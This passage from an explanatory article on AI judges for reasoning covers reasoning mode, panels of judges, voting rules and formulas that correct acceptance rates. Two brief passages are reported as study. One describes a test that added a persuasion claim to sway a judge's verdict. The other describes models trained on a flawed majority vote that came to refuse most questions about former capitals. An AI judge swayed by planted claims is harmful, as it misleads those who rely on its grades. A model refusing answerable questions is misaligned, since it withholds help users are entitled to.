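Most of the gain came from the harder material. Accuracy on the reasoning section rose from 77% to 96%, while accuracy on ordinary chat rose one point from 95%. Safety was the exception, with written criteria reaching 95% and reasoning 88%. Safety verdicts depend on a policy, which a judge can't work out without seeing it. Even with reasoning, the smallest model stayed below 50% on two sections, which is worse than guessing.

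Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter judge, Qwen 3, harder to influence. When Jayarao and colleagues added a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer, the judge kept its verdict 92% of the time with reasoning and 87% without. Hwang and colleagues had found that asking for reasoning tended to increase the effect of persuasion. However, their judge was an older model responding to a request to explain itself, whereas Qwen 3 has a built-in reasoning mode. Choosing the better of two answers, as Qwen 3 did here, is easier than finding one invalid step in a long proof.

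### When several judges are better than one

Another procedure is to ask several judges, or the same judge several times. How much this helps depends on whether the readings miss the same errors. Suppose a judge catches half of all wrong steps in one reading. If each reading has an independent 50% chance of catching each wrong step, three readings will together catch $1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$ of them on average. If every reading catches the same half, more readings will still catch only 50%.

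The rule for combining the readings also matters, as it did in the repeated runs on Hard2Verify. If a judge catches 40% of wrong steps in a single reading, a majority vote over three independent readings catches only about 35%. Counting every flag instead accumulates the false alarms from all three readings.

The system in *Reasoning Jury*, published in August 2026, avoids a plain vote. Each model in a panel first lists the faults it finds, without seeing the others' lists. In one version, a moderator model then reads the solution and merges the lists. In the other, the panel members argue about the disputed faults while the moderator decides who speaks next. This moderator sees only the discussion, which is meant to stop it from acting as an extra judge. Wang and colleagues tested six panels on Hard2Verify, and these are the balanced F1 scores with discussion:

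| Panel | Best single member | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and four other strong models | 83.9 | 84.4 |
| The same panel without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 81.7 |
| Five large open models | 69.4 | 80.2 |
| Five small and medium open models | 65.4 | 80.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, three times | 69.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, three times | 60.7 | 72.5 |

The panels improved mainly by catching more wrong steps. A panel barely improved on GPT-5.4 alone, which was already much better than the other members. The three copies of gpt-oss-120b came close to GPT-5.4's score and cost $12.35 in total. One reading by Claude Opus 4.6, which scored lower, cost $79.13.

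On DeltaBench, which has longer traces, the same three copies together scored 61.5. That was 5.8 points above the best single copy and 3.1 above Opus 4.6, but no better than GPT-5.4 alone. The panel gained less on these longer traces, and its score was still low.

Pooling every fault that any panel member had listed, without discussion, produced most of the improvement and did better than discussion in two of the six panels. Majority voting did much worse, catching only 38% to 63% of wrong steps. The choice of moderator changed results by about 3 to 4 points with discussion and about 6 points when the moderator merged the lists by itself.

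The gains from using several copies of one model suggest that many of its misses were lapses that another reading could catch. Extra readings help less when judges share the same error, which can happen even when they come from different developers. In the study by Yue and Vance, five judges from different developers shared the same doubt about former capitals, and their majority vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers. As a result, the two models trained on the vote's verdicts refused to answer 85% and 95% of such questions.

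Wang and colleagues also tested whether a panel's critiques help a model correct itself. A panel read 1,920 solutions to problems from a 2026 mathematics competition and flagged 372 of the 384 with wrong answers, along with 505 of the 1,536 with right ones, so 57.6% of the flagged solutions already had right answers. The solver then tried the flagged problems again. It got 71.2% right when given only the locations of the suspect steps, and 76.2% when also given an explanation of what was wrong with them. Some of the rise from 57.6% to 71.2% may come from having another try.

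### Correcting an average

A judge with known error rates can still give a good estimate of how many solutions are correct. If it accepts a share $y$ of all solutions, the formula for the reported share from Collot and colleagues can be solved for the true share $x$:

$$x = \frac{y - (1 - \text{TNR})}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}.$$

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct solutions and rejects 60% of wrong ones, so it accepts the other 40% of wrong ones by mistake. If it accepts 70% of a new batch,

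$$x = \frac{0.70 - 0.40}{0.95 - 0.40} = \frac{0.30}{0.55} \approx 55\%.$$

In a batch of 1,000 solutions, about 545 would be correct and 455 wrong. The judge would accept about 518 of the correct ones and 182 of the wrong ones, which add up to the 700 it accepted.

The accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of the two rates, which vary with the material. If the errors in the new batch are subtler and the judge rejects only 40% of wrong solutions, the same 70% acceptance rate means that $0.10/0.35 \approx 29\%$ of the solutions are correct. The gap between GPT-5's results on Hard2Verify and GPT-5.2 Pro's on university proofs shows that differences of this size occur. Anyone using the formula should therefore estimate the rates by having people grade a random sample of the same batch, rather than borrow them from a published benchmark.

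A small sample leaves the judge's rejection rate very uncertain. If people find 40 wrong solutions and the judge has rejected 24 of them, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 74%. With the other figures unchanged, the true share of correct solutions could be from 37% to 64%.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to get more out of a small sample. They estimate the share of failures $\theta$ together with the judge's error rates, using both the items that people have labeled and the much larger set that only the judge has labeled. Let $T$ be the share of failures that the judge flags, $F$ the share of good answers that it flags, and $q = \theta T + (1-\theta)F$ the share of all answers that it flags. The method picks the values that maximize

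$$\begin{aligned}
\ell ={}& n_{11}\log(\theta T) + n_{10}\log\big(\theta(1-T)\big) + n_{01}\log\big((1-\theta)F\big) \\
&+ n_{00}\log\big((1-\theta)(1-F)\big) + m_1 \log q + m_0 \log(1-q).
\end{aligned}$$

The $n$ terms count the answers that both people and the judge labeled. For example, $n_{10}$ counts the answers where people found a failure and the judge did not. The $m$ terms count the answers that only the judge labeled, split into flagged and unflagged.

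Shen and colleagues add limits on how good or bad the judge can be. They use the human labels to calculate a range for $T$ and another for $F$, each with a 75% probability of containing the true rate, and search only inside those ranges. For the judge that rejected 24 of 40 wrong solutions, the range would be about 51% to 68%. These limits stop a few unusual labels from pulling the estimate towards implausible error rates.

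On tests with toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the limits cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and using separate error rates for each group cut it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. These figures correspond to reductions of up to about 5% and 16% in the typical size of an error. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

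If the limits are wrong, however, they bias the result, and collecting more data doesn't remove that bias if the limits stay fixed. With enough data, an unconstrained estimate therefore becomes more accurate. When failures are rare, a mistake about the false-alarm rate $F$ matters most, because most answers are good and even a small error in $F$ affects many of them. Shen and colleagues didn't test the method on reasoning, where a judge's error rates may vary more from one problem to the next.

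These methods correct only the average. In the batch of 1,000, about 26% of the accepted solutions are wrong, but the calculation doesn't show which ones. Rejections are more informative, since about 91% of the 300 rejected solutions are wrong. A student or journal editor who needs to know whether a particular proof is correct still needs someone to check it.
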